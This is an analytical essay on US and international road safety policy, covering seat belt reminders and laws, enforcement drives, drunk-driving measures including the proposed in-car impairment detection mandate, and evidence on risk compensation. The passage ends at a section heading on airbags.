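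NHTSA replaced the interlock with a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. It tested this reminder and several alternatives in 818 rental cars at the Phoenix airport. Observers found 13.1 percent of drivers wearing lap and shoulder belts with the eight-second system and 12.8 percent with no reminder, an insignificant difference even though renters had no reason to disconnect the system. A light that stayed on until the driver buckled up, combined with a sensor that drivers couldn't defeat by fastening the belt in advance, did better. The Transportation Research Board found no empirical basis for the four-to-eight-second standard, which was still in force in 2004.

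### More persistent reminders

Many newer cars have seat belt reminders that are much harder to ignore. IIHS began rating reminders in 2022 and gives its top rating only if the sound lasts at least 90 seconds for an unbelted person in either row. Motor1's *This Startling Statistic Is Why Seatbelt Reminders Have Gotten So Annoying* reports that nearly 70 percent of the 2025 models IIHS tested earned that rating. According to Jessica Jermakian, who oversees vehicle research at IIHS, persistent reminders get more people to buckle up. These reminders reach part-time users, such as people who forget or who skip the belt on short trips and in taxis.

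A persistent chime is more likely to work now than in 1972, when most drivers were not part-time belt users. Someone who wears a belt on most trips already accepts it, so a chime that lasts longer than they will tolerate may be enough. IIHS has also revisited the interlock, testing a version that lets the engine start but keeps the car out of gear. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes a trial with 32 volunteers in Maryland who had all recently been cited for not wearing a belt and admitted to being part-time users. IIHS concluded that such a device could raise belt use, but the volunteers drove a car supplied for the study, so the trial has a limitation similar to the rental-car problem of 1973.

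US rules have begun to catch up with the better reminders. In January 2025, NHTSA issued a rule that extends the required warning from the driver's seat to the front passenger and rear seats. Motor1's *Buckle Up* reports that in the front, a chime must sound for at least 30 seconds after the car starts or until people buckle up, and a second chime must sound while the car is moving until they do. For the rear seats, the driver must see a visual alert for at least 60 seconds, and a sound must last at least 30 seconds if someone unfastens a belt while the car is moving.

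NHTSA gave manufacturers until September 1, 2026, to install front-seat reminders and a year longer for rear-seat reminders. Volkswagen and a carmakers' trade association asked for more time, and in April 2026 NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026) postponed both deadlines.

### Belt-use laws

Laws had produced much larger gains in other countries long before the United States tried them. Extensive media campaigns in Australia from 1967 to 1969 brought belt use to about 22 percent. Victoria passed the first belt-use law in 1970, the other states followed, and use across the country rose to about 75 percent. In Britain, the Wessex campaign had failed to raise use above a third. Waller and colleagues cite an increase there from between 30 and 40 percent to at least 95 percent after Parliament required belts.

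In the United States, New York passed the first law requiring adults to wear seat belts in 1984. Carmakers then lobbied for similar laws in other states, because the federal government had offered to drop its requirement for automatic restraints if enough of the population was covered by belt laws. By 1987, 31 states had passed them, and national belt use had risen from 14 to 42 percent. In the three years before that rise, NHTSA had recruited doctors, employers and civic groups to promote belts, and use had gone up by only about 3 percentage points.

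Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 4,835 lives in 1984 and 11,292 in 1988, and he credits the increase mainly to these laws. Deaths among occupants of cars and light trucks still rose over the same period, from 30,177 to 34,245. Kahane attributes this to growth in the number of vehicles and the miles they traveled, and says deaths would have risen much further without the laws. In his model, vehicle technology prevented 13.6 percent of potential deaths in 1984 and 24.7 percent in 1988. However, because the model works backward from actual deaths, it can't independently confirm that the laws saved these people.

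The evidence that laws changed *behavior* is more direct, since observers could count how many people wore belts. But the laws overlapped with other influences, including the advertisements with the crash-test dummies Vince and Larry, which the Ad Council and the Department of Transportation launched in 1985. *Seat Belt Education (1985-Present)*, from the advertising education foundation AEF, ranks the campaign among the most influential in driving safety. A national rise in belt use from 1984 to 1987 therefore can't show how much was due to the advertisements and how much to the laws. Comparisons between places with different laws, or between periods of strong and weak enforcement in the same place, are more informative.

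A primary seat belt law lets police stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt, while a secondary law lets them issue a citation for it only after stopping the driver for something else. In 2002, belt use was 80 percent in places with primary laws and 69 percent in the remaining states, nearly all of which had secondary laws. Drivers in states that chose primary laws may have been more willing to wear belts to begin with, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because when states switched from secondary to primary enforcement, belt use rose almost immediately by more than 10 points on average, about the same as the gap between the two groups.

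### Enforcement drives

American belt laws raised use by more than 30 percentage points on average in the states that adopted them, but use often fell somewhat within a year. Police enforcement could reverse the decline. In Elmira, New York, a heavily publicized enforcement drive raised belt use from 49 to 77 percent, according to a 1987 IIHS study. This was a before-and-after comparison in one town, so it is weak evidence on its own.

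A trial in British Columbia also followed a control community without the extra enforcement. The Canadian transport department ran television announcements about belts during the trial, which could have confounded the result, according to *The effectiveness of increased police enforcement as a general deterrent*. But belt use in the control community showed no general increase. If the national announcements had caused the gain in the test community, they should have had some effect in the control community too.

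In later campaigns across several American states, belt use rose more where officers could stop a car for a belt offense alone. After an average of five waves of publicized enforcement, it rose by 16 or 17 percentage points in states with primary laws, which allow such stops. In states with secondary laws, which do not, it rose by 5 or 6 points, roughly a third as much.

Click It or Ticket, the best-known American program, began in North Carolina in 1993. A typical campaign starts with news coverage, continues with paid advertising and ends with two weeks of visible policing. According to *Fatal Motor Vehicle Crashes in Upstate and Long Island New York*, earlier evaluations found higher belt use in at least 43 of 50 participating states and territories. The federally funded counts of belt use take place about three weeks after a campaign, so they are better evidence of an initial response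 than of a lasting one.

Measurement problems can also make a campaign look more or less successful than it was. During a national campaign in 1991, NHTSA's survey of 19 cities showed belt use rising 2 percentage points in a year, while the combined state surveys showed a rise of about 6. Both showed an increase, but estimates of any one campaign's exact effect should be treated with some caution. The longer record is more reliable, with a single national survey showing belt use rising from 61 to 71 percent between 1996 and 2000, as states strengthened their laws and ran more of these campaigns.

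### Why laws succeeded where advice failed

Most Americans already believed that seat belts save lives when only about one in seven wore one. Many non-users in the 1978 survey mistakenly thought belts were dangerous. But occasional users mostly complained that belts were confining and bothersome, and television messages can do little about that discomfort.

A more promising explanation is that experience gives drivers little reason to buckle up, because nearly every unbelted trip ends without injury. A fine is trivial compared with death, but where police enforce the law, an unbelted driver is much more likely to be fined than killed. The National Academies list the visibility of the behavior, the chance of being caught and the severity of the punishment among the factors that make a law effective, but caution that researchers only partly understand their relative importance. Seat belt use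 is fairly visible, because an officer can often see the strap from outside the car.

The evidence on fines fits this account. In 1998 and 1999, belt use averaged 6 percentage points higher in states where the fine and court costs totaled at least $30 than in states where they totaled less. That is only a correlation, but injury rates in Texas fell when the state introduced fines for not wearing a belt. In North Carolina, traffic injuries fell more when police issued citations than when they issued warnings. The state had a belt law in both periods, so the law's existence alone can't explain the difference.

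Habit probably matters as well. Someone who buckles up for months to avoid a fine may eventually do it without thinking about the police. The interlock was supposed to build the same habit, but an owner could disconnect it in the first week and go back to driving as before. Drivers could not turn off police enforcement. This may be the most important difference between the two mandates, since both were coercive and both were unpopular at first. But habit can't be the full explanation. If people quickly came to buckle up automatically, belt use would not have fallen within a year of so many new laws. Workplace schemes that offered prizes for wearing belts also lost much of their effect once the prizes stopped.

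Social norms are harder to measure. In the early 1980s, neither the public nor state officials showed much support for belt laws. People in the field commonly credit NHTSA's outreach to doctors, employers and civic groups with building that support, although the outreach itself barely raised belt use. If they are right, persuasion mainly influenced the people who could pass laws, which then got drivers to wear belts. This would also explain why a public that rejected coercion in 1978 tolerated it a decade later. But this account relies on participants' recollections, and carmakers' lobbying is a competing explanation for why the laws passed.

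### The drivers who buckle up last

As belt use rises, the people who remain unbelted differ more and more from everyone else. Jermakian points out that belt use is over 90 percent, but about half of the people who die in vehicles are unbelted. Motor1 reports that the share was 48 percent of 22,713 deaths in 2024, according to federal data.

Non-users will inevitably be somewhat overrepresented among deaths, because belts save some of their wearers. Suppose that 90 percent of people wear belts, that a belt cuts the risk of death by 45 percent, and that users and non-users are equally likely to have a crash that would kill an unbelted person. Out of every 100 people, the 10 non-users then contribute 10 units of risk, and the 90 users contribute 90 × 0.55, or 49.5. Non-users would account for 10 out of 59.5 units, or about 17 percent of deaths. To account for 48 percent, they would have to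 be roughly 4.6 times as likely as users to have such a crash.

The multiple is rough. The state surveys that follow Click It or Ticket drives cover only the front seats, while the death count presumably includes the back, where fewer people buckle up and, according to Motor1, 18 states don't require adults to. Belts also work better in some vehicles than in others. But no reasonable adjustment would bring the multiple close to one. This is the selective non-use that, according to the National Academies, keeps belt laws from saving as many lives as expected.

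The remaining non-users therefore matter out of proportion to their number. About 10,900 unbelted people died in 2024. If belts would have prevented 45 percent of those deaths, universal use would have saved around 4,900 people. NHTSA expects its new reminder rule to save about 50 people a year once fully in effect. That figure is low partly because nearly all new cars already warn the front passenger. A chime also works best on people who forgot to buckle up, and many of those who die unbelted probably did not forget.

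## Campaigns, laws and alcohol-sensing devices against drunk driving

Drunk driving is the hardest case for the rule that passive protection should come first. Avoiding it is harder than fastening a seat belt, because the driver has to find another way home and has to make that decision after drinking. For decades, carmakers also had no device they could build into ordinary cars to stop a drunk person from driving. Airbags and guardrails could protect people in a crash, but preventing drunk driving was left to policies aimed at changing behavior.

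In American statistics, a traffic death is alcohol-impaired if at least one driver in the crash had a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 grams per deciliter or more. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, reports 12,429 such deaths in 2023. La Nación's *Oficial y confirmado* cites an NHTSA figure of 11,904 for 2024. The definition doesn't require alcohol to have caused the crash, but NHTSA estimates that alcohol was a causal factor in 94 percent of crashes involving a driver over that level.

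The risk on any one trip is small. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Americans drove while impaired by alcohol 127 million times in 2020. Using the number of deaths in 2023, that works out to roughly one death for every 10,000 episodes. As with seat belts, experience therefore gives people little reason to change.

Drunk driving also endangers people who had no part in the decision to drive. In 2019, a driver with almost four times the legal alcohol level killed five members of Rana Abbas Taylor's family, according to The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*. Any measure that kept that driver off the road would have protected the family passively, even if it worked by changing the driver's behavior. Governments therefore have a stronger reason to compel sober driving than seat belt use, because most of the risk of not wearing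 a seat belt falls on the person who makes that choice.

### Measures often lumped together as campaigns

People often describe the effort against drunk driving as one long campaign, but its parts work in different ways and depend on different people.

| Measure | How it is meant to work | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Mass media messages | Persuade people not to drive after drinking, or to stop others from doing so | Drinkers and their friends |
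| Designated-driver programs | Get a group to choose a sober driver before anyone's judgment is affected | The group, and the driver it chooses |
| Citizen groups | Press officials to pass and enforce stricter laws | Legislators, police and courts |
| Blood-alcohol limits | Make a measured level an offense in itself | Police and courts |
| Minimum drinking age | Make alcohol harder for young people to get | Sellers, bartenders and parents |
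| Sobriety checkpoints | Catch drunk drivers who show no obvious sign of it, and make others expect to be caught | Police |
| License suspension | Take offenders off the road | The offender, who has to obey |

Of the laws in this section, only the minimum drinking age has its own estimate of lives saved. NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2012 by Restraint Use and Minimum Drinking Age Laws* (2013) estimates that a minimum age of 21 saved 525 lives in 2012, compared with 12,174 for seat belts and 2,213 for frontal airbags. The law covers only a few years of life, so it could have a large effect on the people it covers even though the total is small. The estimate for 2008 was 716. NHTSA calculates these totals from an estimate of the law's effectiveness, so the decline probably reflects fewer deaths among young people rather than a weaker law.

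Under a blood-alcohol limit, police don't have to prove that someone was driving badly, but driving can be dangerous even below the limit. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), the notice that opened the rulemaking on in-car detection, distinguishes drunk driving, defined as driving at or over the legal limit, from alcohol-impaired driving, which can occur at lower levels.

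It is hard to judge license suspension by the high rate of fatal crashes among drivers who had lost their licenses. These drivers were presumably more dangerous than average to begin with, and might have crashed even more if they had kept their licenses.

The effect of designated drivers is even harder to assess. Advertisements often recommend choosing one, but studies of advertising measure the effect of the whole campaign, so they can't show how much that advice contributed.

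### What advertising achieved

The best evidence on advertising comes from Elder, Shults and colleagues (2004), in *Effectiveness of Mass Media Campaigns for Reducing Drinking and Driving*. Their systematic review counted only crashes and drivers' measured alcohol levels as outcomes, because people can remember a message, or even agree with it, and still drive drunk. They included a study only if other measures against drunk driving stayed about the same during the campaign, or if the researchers adjusted statistically for the changes.

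Eight studies qualified. Crashes fell by a median of 13 percent, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 6 to 14 percent. Crashes that injured someone fell by a median of 10 percent.

These campaigns had a better record than the seat belt campaigns of the 1970s, but they ran under much more favorable conditions. Most bought airtime instead of relying on donated slots, and at least five of the eight studies involved messages that had first been tested on the audience. The campaigns also generally ran in places where police already enforced drunk-driving laws strongly, and Elder and colleagues say it isn't clear whether they would have worked without that enforcement. The American belt campaigns of the 1970s ran without a law requiring people to wear belts.

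A campaign in South Australia shows how advertising and enforcement can work together. Police there had run sobriety checkpoints for several years before a seven-week campaign publicized them. Researchers tested drivers at the roadside before and during the campaign, and used data from an earlier year to adjust for seasonal changes in drinking. The proportion of drivers with alcohol levels that suggest impairment fell by a net 30 percent. The amount of enforcement had not changed, so the drop presumably came from drivers who now thought they were more likely to be caught. The study provides little evidence about how well the checkpoints worked before they were advertised.

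Wichita, Kansas, bought airtime for messages aimed at young men. Kansas City ran the same messages as public service announcements, which reached about half as large a share of its audience, and the estimated effect there was also about half as large. With only two cities, this could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the messages caused the change.

Audiences can badly misunderstand untested messages. When a California campaign urged people to drink in moderation, over a third of those surveyed thought the advertisements were promoting alcohol, and many took them for beer commercials.

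Some of the studies are weak. A Vermont study reported a seemingly impossible net fall of 158 percent in intoxicated drivers by subtracting a 121 percent increase in the comparison area from a 37 percent decrease in the campaign area. Dividing the two changes is more sensible (0.63 / 2.21 ≈ 0.29) and gives a relative fall of about 71 percent. But the samples were so small that the true change in the comparison area could have been anything from a 14 percent fall to a 465 percent rise.

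The best-known campaign, in the Australian state of Victoria, used graphic crash scenes and the line "Drink and drive—You're a bloody idiot!" Its evaluators credited it with a fall in alcohol-related crashes. Critics replied that checkpoints had increased and the economy had slumped during the same period, and that the statistical model had not properly accounted for these changes. New Zealand then ran similar advertisements while its economy and enforcement were stable, and its evaluators also found fewer injury crashes. Later analyses of the New Zealand data showed smaller effects.

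Studies with positive results may also have been more likely to be published, which would make 13 percent too high. Using substitute measures for alcohol-related crashes, such as single-vehicle crashes at night, makes the estimate too low, because some of those drivers were sober and messages against drunk driving could not have prevented their crashes.

Britain's College of Policing reads the research less favorably, concluding that media campaigns have had no overall impact on drunk driving, though some studies suggest a decrease. It adds that well-planned campaigns may help alongside enforcement, which is close to what Elder and colleagues concluded. The finding of no overall impact is easier to reconcile with their conclusion if it describes typical campaigns and theirs describes a small group of unusually good ones.

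In 1985, the National Academies concluded that programs to change alcohol-related behavior voluntarily had produced no sustained reduction in death rates. Most of the eight studies came later, but they don't clearly overturn that conclusion. A driver who stays sober because of a checkpoint isn't acting voluntarily in the relevant sense. Some of the campaigns were also short. The South Australian one lasted seven weeks and those in Kansas lasted six months. The Victorian campaign ran for at least 23 months, but critics disputed its evaluation the most. The studies do show that advertising can reduce crashes, at least for a time, where the police are already active.

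### A smaller share of deaths

Kahane puts the alcohol-impaired share of American traffic deaths at more than 40 percent in 1984 and 31 percent in 2012. It was still about 30 percent in 2023. The decline looks modest partly because it is measured as a share of all traffic deaths. A share of 40 percent means 67 alcohol-impaired deaths for every 100 others, while 31 percent means 45 and 30 percent means 43. Relative to other traffic deaths, alcohol-impaired deaths therefore fell by about a third between 1984 and 2012, and almost all of the decline through 2023 came in that period.

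Policy did not cause all of the decline in drunk driving. Young people became a smaller share of drivers, and women, who drive drunk less often than men, came to drive more of the miles. Both changes would have reduced drunk driving without any new law. Recessions also change how much people travel and for what purpose.

Rising belt use probably raised alcohol's share of the remaining deaths. Drunk drivers were less likely to wear belts, so belts will have saved more people in crashes where everyone was sober. The fall in that share may therefore understate the change in drinking and driving.

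Even with a perfect adjustment for all this, a national trend can't separate the effects of the different efforts, because states adopted stricter laws, police ran more checkpoints and citizen groups grew during the same years. The studies in Elder's review could at least compare a period with advertising to one without it.

### Persuading voters and legislators

Publicity can also reduce drunk driving by changing the law. Elder and colleagues left news coverage out of their estimates, but they cite a 1999 study by Yanovitzky and Bennett that followed coverage of drunk driving from 1978 to 1996. Alcohol-related crashes fell as coverage increased. Most of that association disappeared once Yanovitzky and Bennett accounted for the accompanying legislation, which suggests that news stories reduced crashes mainly by helping to pass laws.

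This evidence is only suggestive, because news coverage, laws and public attitudes all moved in the same direction for 18 years, and a change in attitudes could have produced both the stories and the laws. It also concerns only news, and Elder's eight studies are evidence that advertising can have some direct effect when laws and enforcement stay the same. The view that publicity mattered mainly because it led to laws is therefore better supported for news coverage than for advertising.

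Changing norms could help on its own, because other people are often around before a drunk person drives. A friend can take the keys, or a bartender can stop serving. The National Academies list help from parents and bartenders among the things that make a law more effective. But nobody has cleanly measured how much of the long decline came from norms.

Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), the best-known American citizen group against drunk driving, has worked to change both attitudes and laws for about 45 years. Bereaved relatives have been some of its most prominent advocates. Abbas Taylor campaigned for the federal requirement for detection technology in new cars, and Congress named the measure after her family. MADD called it the most important legislation in its history. Public support doesn't guarantee success. *Lawmakers gut major DUI reform through 'hostile amendments'* (Hepler and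 Lewis, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a California legislative committee gutted a drunk-driving bill that had wide backing in the state capital.

### Ignition interlocks for offenders

An alcohol ignition interlock prevents a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. Many states require people convicted of drunk driving to have one. Unlike license suspension, an interlock lets offenders keep driving to work and doesn't rely on them to stay off the road voluntarily.

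The alcohol interlock, like the seat belt interlock of 1974, is an active measure, because the driver must breathe into it each time they start the car. It is easier to defend politically because it applies to convicted offenders rather than to everyone who buys a new car. If a court can punish tampering, an offender also has more reason to leave the device connected than a car owner did in 1974, but may still be able to borrow another car.

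NHTSA told Congress that interlocks are "proven effective" at preventing drunk driving among people with earlier convictions, but its report gives no effect size and doesn't separate the months when the device is in the car from the period after its removal. An interlock that only blocks the engine would stop preventing offenses once it was removed. For the effect to last, drivers would have to learn to plan their drinking and their travel separately, and a drop in offenses while the device is fitted can't show that they learned this.

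The effect of interlocks on a whole state can also differ from their effect on the people who have them. The statewide effect will be smaller if most drunk drivers have no conviction, or if many offenders never install a court-ordered interlock. It could be larger if the prospect of having an interlock deters people who have never been arrested. A study of a state's total deaths would capture all these effects, but it would also have to separate them from the effects of everything else the state was doing about drunk driving.

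### Detection in every new car

Section 24220 of the infrastructure law of November 15, 2021, directs the federal government to require technology in new passenger vehicles that could reduce drunk driving. The technology must passively detect impairment and then prevent or limit driving. It can detect impairment by measuring alcohol, monitoring how the person drives, or both.

NHTSA missed the November 15, 2024 deadline for the final rule, and Dingell and Lujan (2025) complained to the agency about the delay in *Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act*. The law allows an extension of up to three years, to November 2027, but NHTSA's February 2026 report gives no date for a rule. A critical Blaze Media column of October 24, 2026, *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), noted that the agency had not even proposed one.

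NHTSA says the main obstacle is that nobody has a suitable sensor. It has worked with carmakers since 2008 on a breath sensor and a touch sensor that measures alcohol through the skin. Some state governments are testing a version of the breath sensor in their own vehicles, but the driver has to breathe toward it, so it isn't yet passive. No car in production can passively detect whether a driver's blood alcohol concentration is over 0.08. Cameras that track the driver's eyes and face are already common, but most are designed to detect drowsiness or inattention.

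MADD disputes the claim that the technology doesn't exist, and says manufacturers have it but have not deployed it. Researchers at Virginia Tech, who have less of a stake in the law, agree with NHTSA that it isn't ready. One of them, Naomi Dunn, calls having it in cars by 2027 "optimistic at best" in WSLS's *Federal law could require impaired driver detection technology in new vehicles* (2026).

In June 2026, NHTSA announced plans for a 48-person simulator study of a more advanced camera system, according to National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026). The volunteers will recite strings of numbers while they drive, so the study is mainly a test of distraction. IIHS, the insurers' institute, may act before NHTSA does. It plans to add features that address impaired driving to the criteria for its top safety award by 2030.

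Opponents in Congress have tried to stop the rule altogether. The House rejected an attempt to remove its funding by 268 votes to 164 in early 2026. In June, the House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill with an amendment that Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026) describes as blocking money for the rule. La Nación describes the committee's amendment more mildly, as a delay with further studies and stronger privacy protection. In July, Representative Scott Perry introduced a bill to repeal the requirement, citing privacy and cost, according to McGreevy (2026), in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*

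Sheila Lockwood, a supporter of the technology whose son died in a car driven by an impaired driver, says it could prevent up to 10,000 deaths a year. That is about 84 percent of the 2024 total, and reaching it would require a very accurate device in nearly every car. Manufacturers would need two or three years after a final rule to install the technology, and older cars would stay on the road long after that.

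### False alarms

Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. If the estimate of 127 million impaired-driving episodes is right, about one trip in 1,800 involves an impaired driver. Because impaired trips are so rare, a device that wrongly stops one sober trip in 1,000 will stop more sober drivers than impaired ones. The table shows results for different rates of wrongly stopping sober drivers, assuming the device catches 99.9 percent of impaired drivers.

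| Sober trips wrongly stopped | Number a year | Number a day | Sober drivers' share of all stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 227 million | 620,000 | 64 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23 million | 62,000 | 15 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.3 million | 6,200 | 2 percent |

NHTSA warns that 99.9 percent accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, but does not show how it arrived at that range. The carmakers' trade association warned that one false alarm in 10,000 trips could stop thousands of sober drivers a day. Both estimates are lower than the table's figure.

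These calculations treat every sober driver as equally likely to set off the device, which is probably too pessimistic for a sensor that measures alcohol. NHTSA's complaint is about errors near the legal limit, and most drivers have had nothing to drink. A sensor is much more likely to misread 0.07 as 0.08 than to misread zero as 0.08. A higher trigger would stop fewer people who are under the limit, but it would also let some drunk drivers through, and the law's alcohol-measuring option specifies detection at the legal limit. Cameras have a different problem, because tired or ill people may look impaired without having drunk anything.

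### Privacy and control

A device that checks every driver also monitors sober ones. Representative Michael Cloud has asked who would own the data and whether companies could sell it to the highest bidder. MADD's *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) says that the law doesn't authorize anyone to collect, store, sell or share driver data, and that MADD rejects any system that gives the government or police access. This only partly addresses Cloud's concern, because the lack of authorization doesn't amount to a ban, and carmakers already put cameras in some cars without this law. A rule requiring the sensor to process each reading inside the car and then delete it would address the concern more directly.

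The phrase "kill switch" combines two worries about control. The law creates no remote switch for officials, as even Blaze Media's critical column says, though Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has suggested that the government would control people's cars. Representative Thomas Massie's objection is harder to dismiss because it applies even if no data leaves the car. He imagines a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbor's pet and whose car then classifies her as impaired and shuts down. NHTSA has a related concern that stopping a car in a traffic lane could cause a crash, although keeping a parked car from moving is likely to be effective.

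Chris Swonger, the head of a liquor industry association, defends the requirement by arguing that the technology is passive, like seat belts and airbags. The comparison is right about effort, at least for airbags, since a sober driver would have nothing to do. But it leaves out compulsion, because this device, unlike an airbag, would be an interlock with a passive test and could stop someone from driving. A driver it wrongly stopped would need some way to get the car moving again, and any override that is easy for a sober person to use may be easy for a drunk one too.

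## How built-in protection fails or shifts harm

Built-in protection can fail obviously, as when a car won't start for a sober driver, but it can also fail in ways that are harder to see. Drivers may offset the extra safety by taking more risks, designers may design for the wrong occupant, and a device that protects the buyer may endanger someone else. Economists have argued about the extra risk-taking for fifty years, and the boldest claim is that the car safety rules of the 1960s saved no lives overall.

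### Peltzman's argument

In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman examined the first federal safety rules for cars, which required seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and other devices. Engineering studies implied that annual deaths would have been 20 percent higher without this equipment. Peltzman used economic and other trends to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules, compared it with the actual rate, and concluded that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). Fewer occupants had died, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists had, according to the economist David Henderson's account on Econlib.

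Peltzman's explanation was risk compensation, the hypothesis that people who feel better protected take more risk and so cancel part of the benefit. In the summary by Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, riskier driving saves time that people can use to earn more, and drivers weigh that gain against the expected cost of a crash. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, express the trade-off as an equation, which in simplified form is:

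expected utility = *Y* + *V*(*s*) − *P* × *L* − *c*

Here *Y* is the driver's income, *V*(*s*) is the value of driving at speed *s*, *P* is the chance of a crash that injures the driver, *L* is the cost of the injury, and *c* is the price of an airbag. *P* rises with speed. An airbag lowers *L*, so driving faster adds less to the expected cost of injury, and the best speed goes up. The theory doesn't determine by how much. A driver could keep all the extra safety, lose all of it by driving faster, or even end up less safe than before.

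Henderson points out that a faster trip is a benefit, so people could have gained something even if the death rate stayed flat. He also recalls slowing from at least 65 miles per hour to 55 while his young daughter unbuckled to reach a book behind her seat. This is a convincing example of a driver adjusting his speed to the level of protection, partly because he knew exactly when the protection was missing.

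The more effective a device is, the more crashes have to increase to offset its benefit completely. If a device cuts the risk of dying in a crash by a fraction *e*, equally severe crashes have to increase by *e*/(1 − *e*) to cancel the benefit. A seat belt that is 45 percent effective would require 82 percent more crashes, while an airbag that reduces drivers' deaths by 12 percent would require 14 percent more. Neither device protects pedestrians, so they would bear the full effect of any increase in crashes.

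The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, known as risk homeostasis, that people accept a certain level of risk and adjust their behavior to return to it. On this view, neither airbags nor speed bumps will reduce injuries for long unless people come to want less risk. The long-term record is hard to reconcile with this. According to Kahane, 28,183 occupants of cars and light trucks died over 662 billion vehicle miles in 1960, and 21,696 died over 2,653 billion in 2012. To keep the risk per hour constant, people would have had to drive about five times as fast. Wilde's defenders could say that people now want much less risk, but they would need evidence other than the fall in deaths.

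### Tests of risk compensation

Peltzman's original estimate has not held up well. Robertson objected to how Peltzman combined different kinds of deaths and to some of his proxy measures. Robertson's modified model, which accounted for cars and motorcycles, implied that regulation had reduced deaths. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

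Other economists found more offsetting. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, detected some, but the engineering effects appeared to "swamp" it. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, judged offsetting important, though their estimates were imprecise. It isn't surprising that all these studies disagree, since each estimates one influence on national death rates while many others were changing.

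In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman now calls his 1975 work "primitive" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He stands by the theory and says the remaining debate is about how large the response is in particular cases.

Watching drivers avoids some of the problems with national statistics. Researchers observed drivers in Newfoundland before and after its seat belt law, with Nova Scotia for comparison, and found no sign that Newfoundlanders began to drive faster or follow other cars more closely. The National Academies concluded in 1985 that careful studies based on direct observation had found no increase in risk-taking. But a Dutch road test, described in the workplace safety magazine ISHN, found that people who didn't usually wear seat belts drove faster, followed more closely, changed lanes at higher speeds and braked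 later when they buckled up at the experimenter's request.

Both results could be right. The Newfoundland study covered ordinary drivers, some of whom presumably wore belts already, while the Dutch drivers weren't used to wearing them. This kind of test can't show whether the effect lasts once drivers get used to the belt. The Dutch result is still worrying, because belt laws are least effective with committed non-users.

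Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that most safety research can't detect risk compensation. The risk of dying on the road is the chance of a crash multiplied by the chance of dying in it. Double-pair comparison, the method behind NHTSA's estimates for belts, includes only people who have crashed, so it misses any change in how often people crash. The criticism is fair and applies to much of Kahane's total of lives saved.

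Their numerical evidence is weaker. They report that crash-based studies find belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60 percent, while studies of belt laws find reductions of around 10 percent, and treat the gap as a sign of bias. But a belt law doesn't get everyone to wear a belt. Suppose belts are 45 percent effective and nobody changes how they drive. A law that raises use from 14 to 42 percent, the national increase between 1984 and 1987, would then cut occupant deaths by only 13 percent, and by less if the riskiest drivers ignored it. To the extent that the studies measured the effect of laws, a reduction of roughly 10 percent is what we would expect without any risk compensation.

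One of those studies was by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav. According to Angry Bear's blog post *Peltzman Effect*, they even suggested that buckling up might remind people of the danger and make them drive more carefully.

Stability control is a better test, because Kahane counted fatal crashes rather than deaths per crash. If drivers had responded to the system by taking curves faster, any extra fatal crashes would have reduced its measured benefit, which was still large. Maheshri and Winston criticize control groups like Kahane's because, they say, drivers who get hit through no fault of their own are probably less skilled or attentive than average. But Kahane compared cars of the same model, so this would matter mainly if the kind of people driving those models had changed. Maheshri and Winston also accept that there is credible evidence that even basic automated driving features reduce accidents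 and deaths.

Winston and colleagues had earlier tried to solve the problem by studying both drivers who crashed and drivers who didn't. They surveyed 1,307 people in Washington State and obtained their accident records for 1992 to 1996. In those years, 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers took this to suggest that drivers trade safety for faster trips.

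But only 16 of the recorded accidents caused evident injury or worse, far too few to detect a benefit the size of the airbag's. The collision result arguably counts against risk compensation. An airbag can't prevent a collision, so if it made people drive more recklessly, collisions should have become more common.

Antilock brakes are a more plausible case, since they are meant to prevent collisions and laboratory tests suggested they would. Henderson reports that later studies found drivers with antilock brakes following the car in front more closely. Another possibility is that many drivers didn't use the brakes properly, which would reduce the benefit even if no one chose to take more risk.

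The clearest examples of offsetting come from racing. Henderson cites a 2010 study of NASCAR, the American stock car series, in which a mandatory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious driver injuries but increased the number of accidents per race. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers know what safety equipment they have, and taking a little more risk can win them the race.

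In 1984, the economist Kip Viscusi made a similar argument about parents, claiming that child-resistant packaging for aspirin and other painkillers had a "lulling effect" that made them less careful with medicines. But parents who leave the caps off may do so only because the caps are a nuisance to open. The caps also greatly reduced fatal poisonings, so carelessness is unlikely to have canceled the whole benefit.

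For ordinary drivers, a complete offset therefore looks very unlikely, and a partial one is plausible for some devices. The studies disagree too much to support a single percentage. Offsetting should be smallest for equipment that people never think about, such as a collapsible steering column, and largest when people notice the protection and gain something from taking more risk.

### Airbags and the unbelted man

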